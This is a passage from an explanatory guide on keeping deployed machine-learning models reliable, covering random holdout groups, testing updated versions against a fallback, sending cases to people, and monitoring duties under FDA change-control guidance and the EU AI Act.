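When the stakes are low, the most reliable solution is to not act on the model's predictions for a small random group. A streaming service could withhold retention offers from a random 5% of the customers it would normally target, and use their outcomes to evaluate and retrain the model. A hospital can't ethically withhold a treatment it knows works, so it may have to rely on data from before deployment or from wards that don't yet use the model.

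Some changes in response to a model are real and need a different remedy. Helli and colleagues note that fraudsters adapt to the models that detect them. In that case the new outcomes are correct, and the model should learn from them.

### Test the new version and have a fallback

A remedy creates a new version of the system, so it needs its own test. The team should compare the old version, the new version and a simple fallback on the same recent cases, which must be later than any data used for retraining or recalibration. Before the test, the team should set the minimum acceptable results overall and for each important group.

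Suppose the new version corrects 60 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 cases but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises by two points, with a 95% interval of roughly zero to four. The improvement may be real, but if most of the 40 new mistakes affect one group of patients, the update could still do more harm than good. A silent run, in which the new version processes live data but its outputs aren't used, can then show whether the gain holds in the real pipeline. Keeping the old version ready allows the update to be reversed quickly.

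If no remedy passes the test, the team should stop using the model for the affected cases. It can send them to a person instead. Choosing which cases to send is difficult because the model's confidence may no longer be reliable after a shift, so it is safer to send every case from an unfamiliar hospital or camera. The team also needs to check that people have time to handle these cases. Waymo's remote staff did not have enough time during the San Francisco power cut.

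### Legal duties to monitor and update

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a device it already sells. This could discourage useful updates to AI. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specific future changes in advance, as part of its original application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

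Under the previous version of the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new patients if the retrained model meets a minimum sensitivity on a fixed test. Changes covered by the plan don't need a new marketing application, but some other modifications still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance contains recommendations, and manufacturers don't have to submit a plan.

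In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including monitoring them after they go on sale. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper imposes no new requirements, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out.

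The EU AI Act creates a broader duty to monitor high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring, hiring and medical devices. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to have a monitoring plan. They must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them, and must suspend use and inform the provider if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk. The Act sets no limit on how far accuracy may drop, so providers have to set and justify their own.

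The Act also has a provision similar to the American plans. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented in the original one. Providers of such systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which is one form of the feedback problem described above.

The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so providers need to check which date now applies to their system.
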